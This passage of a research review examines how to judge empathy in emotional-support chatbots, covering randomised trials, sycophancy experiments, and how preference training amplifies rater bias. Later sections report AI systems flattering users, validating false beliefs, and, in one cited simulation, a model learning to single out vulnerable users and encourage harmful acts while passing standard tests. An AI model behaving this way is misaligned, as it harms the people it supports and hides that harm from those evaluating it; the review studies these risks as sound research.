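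Professionals can also underrate their own empathy. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, oncologists rated their own empathy at 62 on average, while their patients rated it at 85. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.12. Patients' ratings were associated with their anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being, but the oncologists' ratings were not associated with any of these. However, the patients supplied both the empathy ratings and the reports of how they felt, so a patient who left in a good mood may have answered all the questions more favourably.

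Supporters may also judge themselves by what they were trying to do. In *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, therapists rated their own empathy higher after emotion-focused conversations than after solution-focused ones, but their clients' ratings did not differ significantly. The therapists knew they had tried harder to explore feelings, but this may not have changed what their clients experienced.

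### What recipients know and what they can miss

Recipients can notice when a supporter has missed something important to them. The 2011 edition of the meta-analysis describes Mark, an anxious 30-year-old who said repeatedly in his first few sessions that his early relationship with his parents had something to do with his problems. His therapist rarely focused on clients' pasts and at first missed why this mattered to him. When she took it up, he became aware of how neglected he had felt as a child. Someone rating a short extract from an early session might well have found her attentive and warm, because her replies closely followed what he said.

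Recipients also differ in what they experience as empathy. *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses* describes earlier research that identified four styles. Clients may perceive empathy when a therapist understands them accurately, shares their emotional state, talks about personal experiences or offers a supportive presence. In one of the disagreements between Kumar and colleagues' raters, the lay rater who found understanding in "I reconnected with an old friend" credited a personal experience, which a lonely recipient might take as a sign that the supporter knows what loneliness is like.

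Asking recipients what a reply got wrong might therefore be more useful than asking only how empathetic it was. In good therapy, according to Elliott and colleagues' 2023 review, the therapist offers an understanding, the client confirms or corrects it, and the therapist adjusts. Researchers could look for the same sequence in conversations with chatbots. If a model suggests that the person left off the guest list feels angry, and the person answers that it is more like guilt, the model's next reply will show whether it has taken the correction into account. Researchers could then credit the model for coming to understand the person, even if its first guess was wrong.

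But recipients may not notice when comforting support is bad for them. Nook and Zaki (2026), in *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, describe how excessive reassurance can reinforce an anxious client's belief that they can't handle threats alone. The reassurance reduces the client's anxiety for a while, so the client has a good reason to rate it highly. Exposure therapy, in which people face what they fear, can require them to stay anxious for a time. Nook and Zaki argue that therapists need to limit how much of the client's anxiety they feel themselves, and cite studies in which therapists who reported more empathy delivered exposure therapy less well.

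Nook and Zaki propose a model of therapy but don't test whether clients overrate reassurance. Most people who confide in a chatbot are also not in exposure therapy. Still, someone who asks a chatbot every evening whether a friend is angry with them could develop a similar habit, and might give every reassuring answer the highest rating.

Recipients are also poorly placed to judge endorsement. The person left off the guest list can say whether a reply felt kind, but doesn't know what the sister intended. If the reply says the sister did it on purpose, a high rating shows only that the recipient found this convincing or welcome.

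Recipients also cannot know how they would have felt without the support. Someone who feels better a month after confiding in a chatbot may sincerely believe that it helped, but they might have felt better by then anyway.

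## Randomised trials that measure how people fare

A randomised trial can show whether a group of people would have felt just as well without a chatbot's support. Researchers randomly assign each person to a chatbot or to something else, such as a waiting list. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, in temperament and luck as well as age, so any later difference beyond random variation comes from what the researchers assigned.

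Trials have an advantage when a model may read emotions better than its raters do, because they can detect the effect of good support even if nobody recognises it as good. If a model notices guilt that the recipient and a panel of psychiatrists would all have missed, and its replies help for that reason, its users should end up better off than users of a less perceptive model. Researchers still have to choose an outcome measure and a comparison for the chatbot, and the results so far depend heavily on both.

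### A chatbot friend or a random classmate

Psychologists at the University of British Columbia tested whether a caring chatbot could make new students less lonely, and published the trial in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. They assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some students texted a randomly chosen classmate. Some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot that the team had instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

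Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a classmate and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. But the researchers found more empathy in the messages from Sam, the chatbot, than in the classmates', so a comparison based on empathy alone would have favoured the option that reduced loneliness less. Students also felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but loneliness fell by about the same amount in both groups.

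The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it, since students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. There are also more practical explanations. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the classmates had briefly met in the laboratory and that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. A classmate can also invite someone to a study group. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with the possible start of a friendship, which is a fair comparison for a lonely student but weak evidence of whose messages were better.

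Most of these students were only mildly lonely, and Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers think chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults, who have fewer people to text.

### Therapy chatbots

Trials of chatbots built for therapy have had better results. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*) reports a 2025 trial with 995 distressed university students in Israel. For 12 weeks, 336 used Kai, a chatbot that combines conversation with exercises from established therapies. Another 331 attended group therapy with licensed psychologists, and 328 joined a waiting list.

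| Difference in average score | Kai minus group therapy | Kai minus waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety after 12 weeks (scale of 0 to 21) | −2.17 | −2.15 |
| Anxiety three months later | −1.65 | −2.08 |
| Well-being after 12 weeks (scale of 0 to 100) | +5.72 | +9.16 |
| Well-being three months later | +6.08 | +10.13 |

Kai's users also scored 1.99 points lower than the waiting list on a 27-point depression scale, but not significantly lower than the therapy group. Post-traumatic stress symptoms didn't differ between any of the groups.

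The two anxiety differences after 12 weeks are almost the same, so group therapy did no better than the waiting list. Kai therefore outperformed a treatment that wasn't reducing anxiety in this trial. Contact time doesn't explain Kai's advantage, because the therapy group met for 90 minutes a week and Kai's users averaged 83. Anat Shoshani, the lead author, credits Kai's availability at times such as late at night, when anxiety builds and no therapist is there.

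Students rated Kai and the human therapists equally warm and professional, according to Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. On those ratings alone, the two would have tied. Within the Kai group, though, higher ratings went with more improvement. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports a path analysis, which estimates how each measure in a chain predicts the next. Students who rated Kai one standard deviation higher were 0.31 standard deviations more engaged, and each additional standard deviation of engagement went with 0.58 standard deviations more improvement. Multiplying the two gives 0.18, the estimated link between ratings and improvement through engagement.

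This suggests that ratings are useful, because people have to keep using a chatbot before it can help them. But the researchers assigned students to Kai, not to warmer or colder versions of it. Students who were already recovering may have written more and rated Kai more highly.

The main result also warrants caution. Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry isn't marked as prospectively registered, so it doesn't establish that the researchers chose their outcomes before they began.

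An earlier trial with 210 participants also compared users of a chatbot, Therabot, with a waiting list. Treatment lasted four weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with generalised anxiety. These figures compare people with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. The comparison with the waiting list is better evidence. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot's users improved more than people on the waiting list did on depression, anxiety and disordered eating.

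Therabot's users trusted it about as much as people trust a human professional, and their outcomes were also good. But the comparison group was on a waiting list and had no conversations to rate. A trial like this can show that a well-liked chatbot helps, but not that a better-liked one would help more.

Other results are weaker. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a 12-week trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients waiting for talking therapy in London. Patients appreciated Wysa as an accessible source of support, but average depression scores changed by almost the same amount in the Wysa group (2.62 points) as in the control group (2.59). The researchers randomised only 76 patients and lost contact with 30, so they could easily have missed a benefit of two or three points. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*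 found that AI chatbots reduced depression by 0.61 standard deviations but had small or non-significant effects on anxiety, stress and well-being.

### Advice and companionship from general chatbots

Most people who confide in AI use a general chatbot, and trials of these chatbots have found little lasting benefit. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran one such trial with 2,302 adults, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had most participants spend 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and had a control group talk to it about hobbies.

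Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Among those who had discussed a hobby, 59.5% had followed some of the advice. Compared with the hobby conversations, the personal ones slightly lowered well-being at first, by 0.09 on a combined score. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04).

Participants' own opinions matched this result. When Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice had made them feel better, the personal and hobby groups gave similar answers. People who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, whether the advice was personal or about hobbies. Without the hobby group, the researchers might have attributed that whole difference to the personal advice.

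The trial tested whether discussing a problem with GPT-4o helps more than having a pleasant conversation with it. Both groups talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show that talking to it did nothing. Participants also had only one 20-minute session.

In a second, longer trial from the institute, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship, for instance by expressing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern that made the model warmer when added to its internal activity and more formal when subtracted.

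Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales of 0 to 100. They also felt 10.3 points more understood. But after a month, emotional health was the same in both groups (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations), and social health differed by a non-significant 0.04.

The extra appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded. They led by 11 points on engagement in the first session and by four by the twentieth. A researcher who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people would go on liking them.

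Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing a possible pattern of dependence, because they became sadder about ending conversations while liking the model less. That share is hard to interpret on its own, since about a quarter of people would have fallen into this group if both measures had risen or fallen at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version, one more person showed the pattern.

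The topic of conversation also mattered slightly. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed British politics. But they ended up about where a separate group did after a single session, so the difference doesn't show that the emotional conversations did harm. However, researchers hadn't assigned people at random between these two studies.

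OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial that measured loneliness and dependence directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People spent the most time with the engaging voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, which suggests that they liked it.

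The effects were tiny. On a loneliness scale of 1 to 4, people with the engaging voice scored 0.03 points lower than people who used text, and people given personal topics scored 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own. These figures are adjusted for time spent, which is risky because the voice affected how long people talked. Someone who talks to an engaging voice for six minutes may be quite different from someone who types for six minutes, so the adjustment can bring back differences that randomisation removed.

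Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial. The researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to more use. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would have been without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group, and 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on social health.

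### Sycophantic replies

Ratings and outcomes conflict most sharply in trials of sycophancy. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the rest.

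| Sycophantic minus critical model, on seven-point scales | Difference |
|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 |

People also called the two models objective equally often, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Asking users whether a chatbot is objective is therefore unlikely to reveal that it affirms them too much.

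The experiment doesn't establish how much of the difference came from flattery. A model that tells people their actions were unjustified may make them more willing to apologise, whether or not they should. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic AI with a neutral model that offered several perspectives and took no side. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people took part, and a single sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person more than a neutral one did. Criticism may therefore explain part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

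In their main trial, 1,364 Americans either talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model every other day for three weeks, or talked to no model. People with the sycophantic model felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. At the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent just as much time with other people.

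Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that understands people effortlessly raises the standard by which they judge their friends. Participants who used the neutral model felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. With the sycophantic model, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. The idea is plausible, but the team treated social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so another trial should confirm the drop before anyone relies on it.

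### Why a higher rating may not mean more recovery

Researchers often use a quick measure, called a surrogate, in place of a slower one that they care about more. Clients' ratings of empathy correlate with recovery in psychotherapy, so they look like a reasonable surrogate for it. But that correlation comes from existing conversations, and it may not hold when a developer changes a model to raise its ratings.

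Suppose 100 people use a chatbot for a month, and 50 of them rate it highly. The developer then makes it more flattering, and 30 of the people who had rated it poorly now rate it highly, but the change has no effect on anyone's recovery.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate it highly | 50, of whom 30 recover | 80, of whom 42 recover |
| People who rate it poorly | 50, of whom 20 recover | 20, of whom 8 recover |
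| Total who recover | 50 | 50 |
| Correlation between rating and recovery | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Before the change, 60% of the satisfied users recovered and 40% of the others did. Applying those rates afterwards would predict 56 recoveries (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20), but there are still only 50. Checking the correlation again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because satisfied users still recover more often than dissatisfied users.

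A better check is to compare two versions of support in a randomised trial and see whether the higher-rated one also has better outcomes. Several of the trials allow this.

| Comparison | How recipients judged the support | How they fared |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues: advice with or without personal details about the user | Slightly more beneficial with details, among people who followed it | Slightly higher well-being with details |
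| Shoshani and colleagues: Kai or group therapy | Equally warm and professional | Less anxiety with Kai |
| Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | Relationship-seeking model more likeable | No significant difference in health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic or neutral model | Sycophantic model more understanding and helpful | Slightly less social satisfaction with the sycophantic model |
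| Cheng and colleagues: sycophantic or critical model | Sycophantic model's responses higher in quality | Less willingness to repair conflicts with the sycophantic model |

Ratings and outcomes clearly agreed only about personal details. The table probably overstates how often they conflict, because researchers designed the sycophancy trials to look for such conflicts. A change that only made a model better at noticing distress might well improve both ratings and outcomes.

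Asking people whether a model is helpful can guard against charm, but apparently not against flattery that feels like help. Kirk and colleagues' participants found the relationship-seeking versions more likeable but no more helpful, so asking about helpfulness would have predicted the lack of benefit. But Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did find the sycophantic model more helpful.

### How many people a trial needs

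Support from a chatbot probably has small effects on most people, and small effects require large trials. Researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations. With an effect of 0.2, about 58% of the people who received the support would score better than the average person who didn't. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect, 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists (its power).

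| Effect in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

A trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. If 35% drop out, it has to start with about 605 people per group to finish with 393.

The loneliness trial had about 99 students per group, which by this formula gives it only a 29% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Its result for Sam therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit over journaling. The formula somewhat underestimates this chance, because researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the adjustment reduces the number needed per group from 393 to 201. The trial would still have only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

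Kirk and colleagues' finding of no difference is far more informative than the Wysa trial's finding of almost no difference. Kirk and colleagues' interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which excludes even quite small average benefits from relationship-seeking. The Wysa trial had 46 patients left at the end, so its result excluded very little.

Trials this large are expensive to use for routine decisions, and collecting ratings of a few hundred conversations is much easier. To detect differences of 0.1 between any two of ten versions of a model, a developer would need 15,700 people, and more to allow for chance findings among the 45 possible comparisons.

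### What outcome measures miss

Nearly all of these outcomes come from questionnaires answered by people who knew whether they had been talking to a chatbot. Someone who is grateful to Kai may report slightly less anxiety than they feel, just as they may rate Kai generously. Someone disappointed to be on a waiting list may report more. Interviews by clinicians who don't know which group a person was in would help. Kirk and colleagues tried measuring behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their model at the end of the month, which 44% did. This measures attachment better than a questionnaire does, but it doesn't measure health.

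Drop-out can create an effect where there is none. In the Kai trial, about 35% of each group was missing at the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Even when drop-out rates are similar, the comparison can be biased if different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose a chatbot group and a waiting list each start with 100 people, of whom 50 improve and 35 drop out. If people leave the waiting list at random, about half of those remaining will have improved. If 30 of the 35 who leave the chatbot group had not improved, 45 of the remaining 65 will have, or 69%. Statistical methods for missing data can correct for some of this bias, but only if the researchers know enough about the people who left.

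The choice of comparison can change a trial's conclusion as much as the choice of outcome. Kai and Therabot did well against a waiting list, where people get nothing. Sam did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal, and worse than a classmate. A waiting list may be the realistic alternative for someone with no access to therapy, but it overstates the chatbot's benefit for a student who would otherwise have texted a friend.

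Results also depend on when they are measured. In *Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026), 279 people vented to a supporter that was always an AI. Their stress and loneliness fell immediately, whether or not they believed a human was involved. In the trials that followed people for weeks, such immediate relief often led to little lasting benefit. Early harm can also fade, as did the dip in well-being after personal conversations in the study by Luettgau and colleagues.

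None of the trials followed people for as long as a year. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a survey that did, in which 2,000 adults reported their chatbot use and loneliness four times. More chatbot use predicted slightly more loneliness later, and more loneliness predicted more chatbot use. Because participants chose how much to use chatbots, something else, such as a divorce, could explain both their chatbot use and their loneliness.

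A trial that measures only users can also miss harm to other people. If a chatbot persuades someone that their sister left them off the guest list on purpose, the user may feel better and report fewer symptoms while the sister loses contact with them. Cheng and colleagues asked users whether they intended to repair a conflict, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked them how satisfying their relationships were, but neither team asked the other people in those relationships. Trials could start by asking a partner or close friend of each participant a few questions.

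Finally, trials take longer than models stay current, so findings about a specific model go out of date quickly. The Kai trial began in April 2025, and its results appeared a year later. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which developers have since replaced several times. Findings about a kind of behaviour, such as agreeing with users about who is to blame, should last longer because they depend more on how people react than on which model they are talking to.

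### Whether outcomes should overrule ratings

Outcomes should override ratings when the two conflict, mainly because people usually ask for support to make something in their lives better. Ratings are useful mostly for predicting that improvement, and the prediction was wrong if a trial shows that people fared worse with the version they preferred. This argument gets stronger as models improve, because raters who can't see why a reply is good or bad are less useful, while a symptom scale works equally well for a model of any ability.

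One objection is that comfort matters for its own sake. A grieving person may want company for an evening, and their depression score a month later is a poor test of whether they got it. Sam relieved students' negative moods, which was worth something even though they stayed lonely.

A chatbot can also improve outcomes through bad methods. It could reduce someone's anxiety by assuring them that a lump is harmless, or their loneliness by pretending to be a person, and both might look like successes on a questionnaire. Researchers also have to decide which outcomes count, and users may not share their priorities. For example, a trial might count repairing a conflict as a success when the user doesn't think it's worth repairing.

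If a large trial shows that a general behaviour harms people, high ratings are a poor reason to keep it, particularly when the harm falls on someone who never agreed to use the chatbot. A null result deserves less weight than evidence of harm, and should overrule only claims of benefits large enough for the trial to have detected. The Wysa trial gives no good reason to dismiss patients who said the chatbot helped them. Kirk and colleagues' trial does make it reasonable to doubt that a more affectionate model would improve its users' health.

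Ratings are also still needed to judge individual replies, because a trial that follows people for a month can't show whether one sentence was a mistake. Trials can improve those ratings by showing which questions and which raters favour the kinds of reply that later help people. To find this out, researchers would need to collect ratings from recipients, lay raters, experts and AI judges in the same trial, and compare each group's ratings with how the recipients fared.

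## Training models on ratings of emotional support

Biased ratings can mislead researchers, and a model trained on them may also repeat the bias in every conversation. Training can also enlarge the bias, turning a slight preference among raters into something the model does nearly every time.

### From raters' choices to a reward

Preference-based training usually starts with a model writing two replies to the same message and a rater picking the better one. For example, if someone was left off their sister's guest list, one reply might agree with their view of what happened and the other might reframe it.

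Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is the logistic function of the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−gap), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

Raters are expected to split evenly when responses A and B have the same score, to choose A 73% of the time when it scores 1 point higher, and to choose A 88% of the time when it scores 2 points higher.

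Developers then adjust the original model so that it writes replies with higher rewards. They also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a model that pursues reward without limit can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the result that this process would reach if it worked perfectly. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.) The new probability of each reply is proportional to:

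starting probability × e^(reward / penalty weight)

### How a small preference grows

Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply over the reframing reply 55% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. With a penalty weight of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(0.20 / 0.05), which is about 55. A model that initially wrote the two replies equally often would then write the agreeing one 98% of the time.

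The table shows how often the trained model would write the agreeing reply, starting from 50%.

| How often raters prefer the agreeing reply | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The mix of replies the model gives matches the raters' preferences when the penalty weight is 1, but as the weight is lowered, the model increasingly gives whichever reply the majority prefers.

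The same mechanism can amplify good judgment. If raters choose the more perceptive reply 55% of the time, training will make perceptive replies far more common. But raters who can't tell which reply reads the writer's feelings better will choose each one about half the time, so training won't reward the model for being more perceptive. If those raters also slightly prefer replies that endorse the writer's view, the model will become more agreeable but no more perceptive, and its ratings will still go up.

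Training can increase endorsing replies even if raters object to blatant endorsement. Suppose the starting model writes a reframing reply 50% of the time, a mildly endorsing reply 45% of the time and a blatantly endorsing one 5% of the time. Against the reframing reply, raters choose the mild endorsement 55% of the time and the blatant endorsement only 5% of the time. Endorsing replies then have a lower average reward than reframing ones. But with a penalty weight of 0.05, training removes the blatant endorsements and raises the mild ones to 98% of all replies. Shapira and colleagues show that the difference in average reward reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

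Starting with a model that rarely writes the agreeing reply offers some protection. If it does so 1% of the time, the same training raises that to 36%. Real training also falls short of the ideal result, because developers have limited data, combine several rewards and often stop early. The 55 to 1 figure therefore illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast for any particular chatbot.

Shapira and colleagues also checked whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions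 where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

Reward models therefore scored correction higher than agreement more often than not, at least on questions with known answers. In emotional support, raters cannot look up what the sister intended, so they have less reason to prefer a correction, and the bias towards agreement could be stronger.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person is likely to share the mistaken belief. If they are right, training on recipients' ratings carries an especially high risk of teaching models to endorse mistaken beliefs, even though recipients know best whether they felt understood.

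### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

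The amplification argument would predict this, but the update isn't a clean test because it also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the weight of each reward.

Before launch, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on users' approval to judge whether the training had worked. If users tend to like endorsement, a test like that will pass a model because of the fault it should catch. The testers' unease was a better guide in this case, but one case can't show how often such unease is justified.

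At the time, OpenAI's launch checks had no specific test for sycophancy and did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. The company said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch. Later that year, it had clinicians review replies that touched on emotional reliance. Such reviews can catch a reply that encourages someone to depend on a chatbot. But dependence develops over weeks, so detecting it requires a study more like the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

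### What Claude's users approved of

Ratings from real users show a similar conflict. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could disempower users. Such conversations could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

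Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among moderate and severe cases combined, the beliefs at risk were most often about what other people thought or felt, and the distortion came most often from sycophantic validation. For example, a reply might tell someone why their sister left them off a guest list.

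The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings varied with the type of harm. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude wrote or helped write. Many regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." Conversations of this kind had a lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In another group of about 50, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality, and most still believed them. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were rated above average.

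These figures don't show that users preferred disempowering replies to better ones, because users didn't see any alternatives. Someone who asks for confirmation may be easy to please, and might have given a more careful reply a thumbs-up too. The classifiers also made mistakes. Still, if users noticed and disliked this kind of reply, they should have rated it below average.

A reward model doesn't have to inherit all of this bias. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies were neither much more nor much less disempowering than the replies as a whole. The reward model was therefore safer than user approval would suggest, but it did little to discourage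 disempowering replies.

### What thumbs-up data leave out

Most users never rate a reply. If 30 out of 1,000 users press thumbs-up and 10 press thumbs-down, the approval rate is 75%, and the other 960 users don't affect it. A change that pleased ten more users enough to press thumbs-up would raise approval to 80%, even if it left a hundred users who don't rate worse off.

A thumbs-up also doesn't record what the user liked. The person left off the guest list might press it because the reply was kind, because it agreed about the sister, or because it arrived at midnight when nobody else was awake. A reward model is trained on the approval without the reason for it, so if kindness and agreement usually appear together in the replies it learns from, it may reward both.

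Users rate a conversation before most of its consequences occur, and the other people it affects don't get to rate it. If a user sends their sister an angry message the morning after the conversation, neither her reaction nor the user's regret will change the thumbs-up they gave the night before. The model also gets no credit for asking a question that the user disliked at the time but found useful a week later.

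### Training on simulated approval

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had shown in simulation how badly training on user feedback could go. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it higher when it supported them. The chatbot's replies were safe at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the harmful behavior.

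The model learned to give harmful replies when every user rewarded them, and also when only 2% did. In the second case, it picked out those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

A model that can detect which users are lonely or easily led can adapt its support to them, but training it on their approval could teach it to exploit them. This risk could grow as models get better at reading emotions. Williams and colleagues point out that using paid raters reduces the risk somewhat, because the model usually has no information about individual raters and can learn only what pleases raters on average.

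The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a small minority of users who reward harmful replies may be enough to train a model to give such replies, and that average scores can hide the harm. It can't show how many real users reward harmful replies, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so.

### Training for warmth

Training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate, even when no rater is involved. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in warmer language while keeping their content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions factual questions. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models'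 error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
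| A false belief | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are well above these averages and presumably describe particular models and contexts.

The training process itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on colder versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models'. The warm models did about as well as before on general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could easily have missed the problem.

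Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn from human conversations in which people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind. If so, raters who reward warmth could increase models' agreement with false beliefs without intending to. But warmth and agreement don't always rise together. In the study by Chi and colleagues, telling a model to act as a therapist made its replies more soothing and slightly less endorsing. The warmth experiment also used five old models and questions with factual answers, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current models giving emotional support.

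### Rewarding a simulated user's feelings

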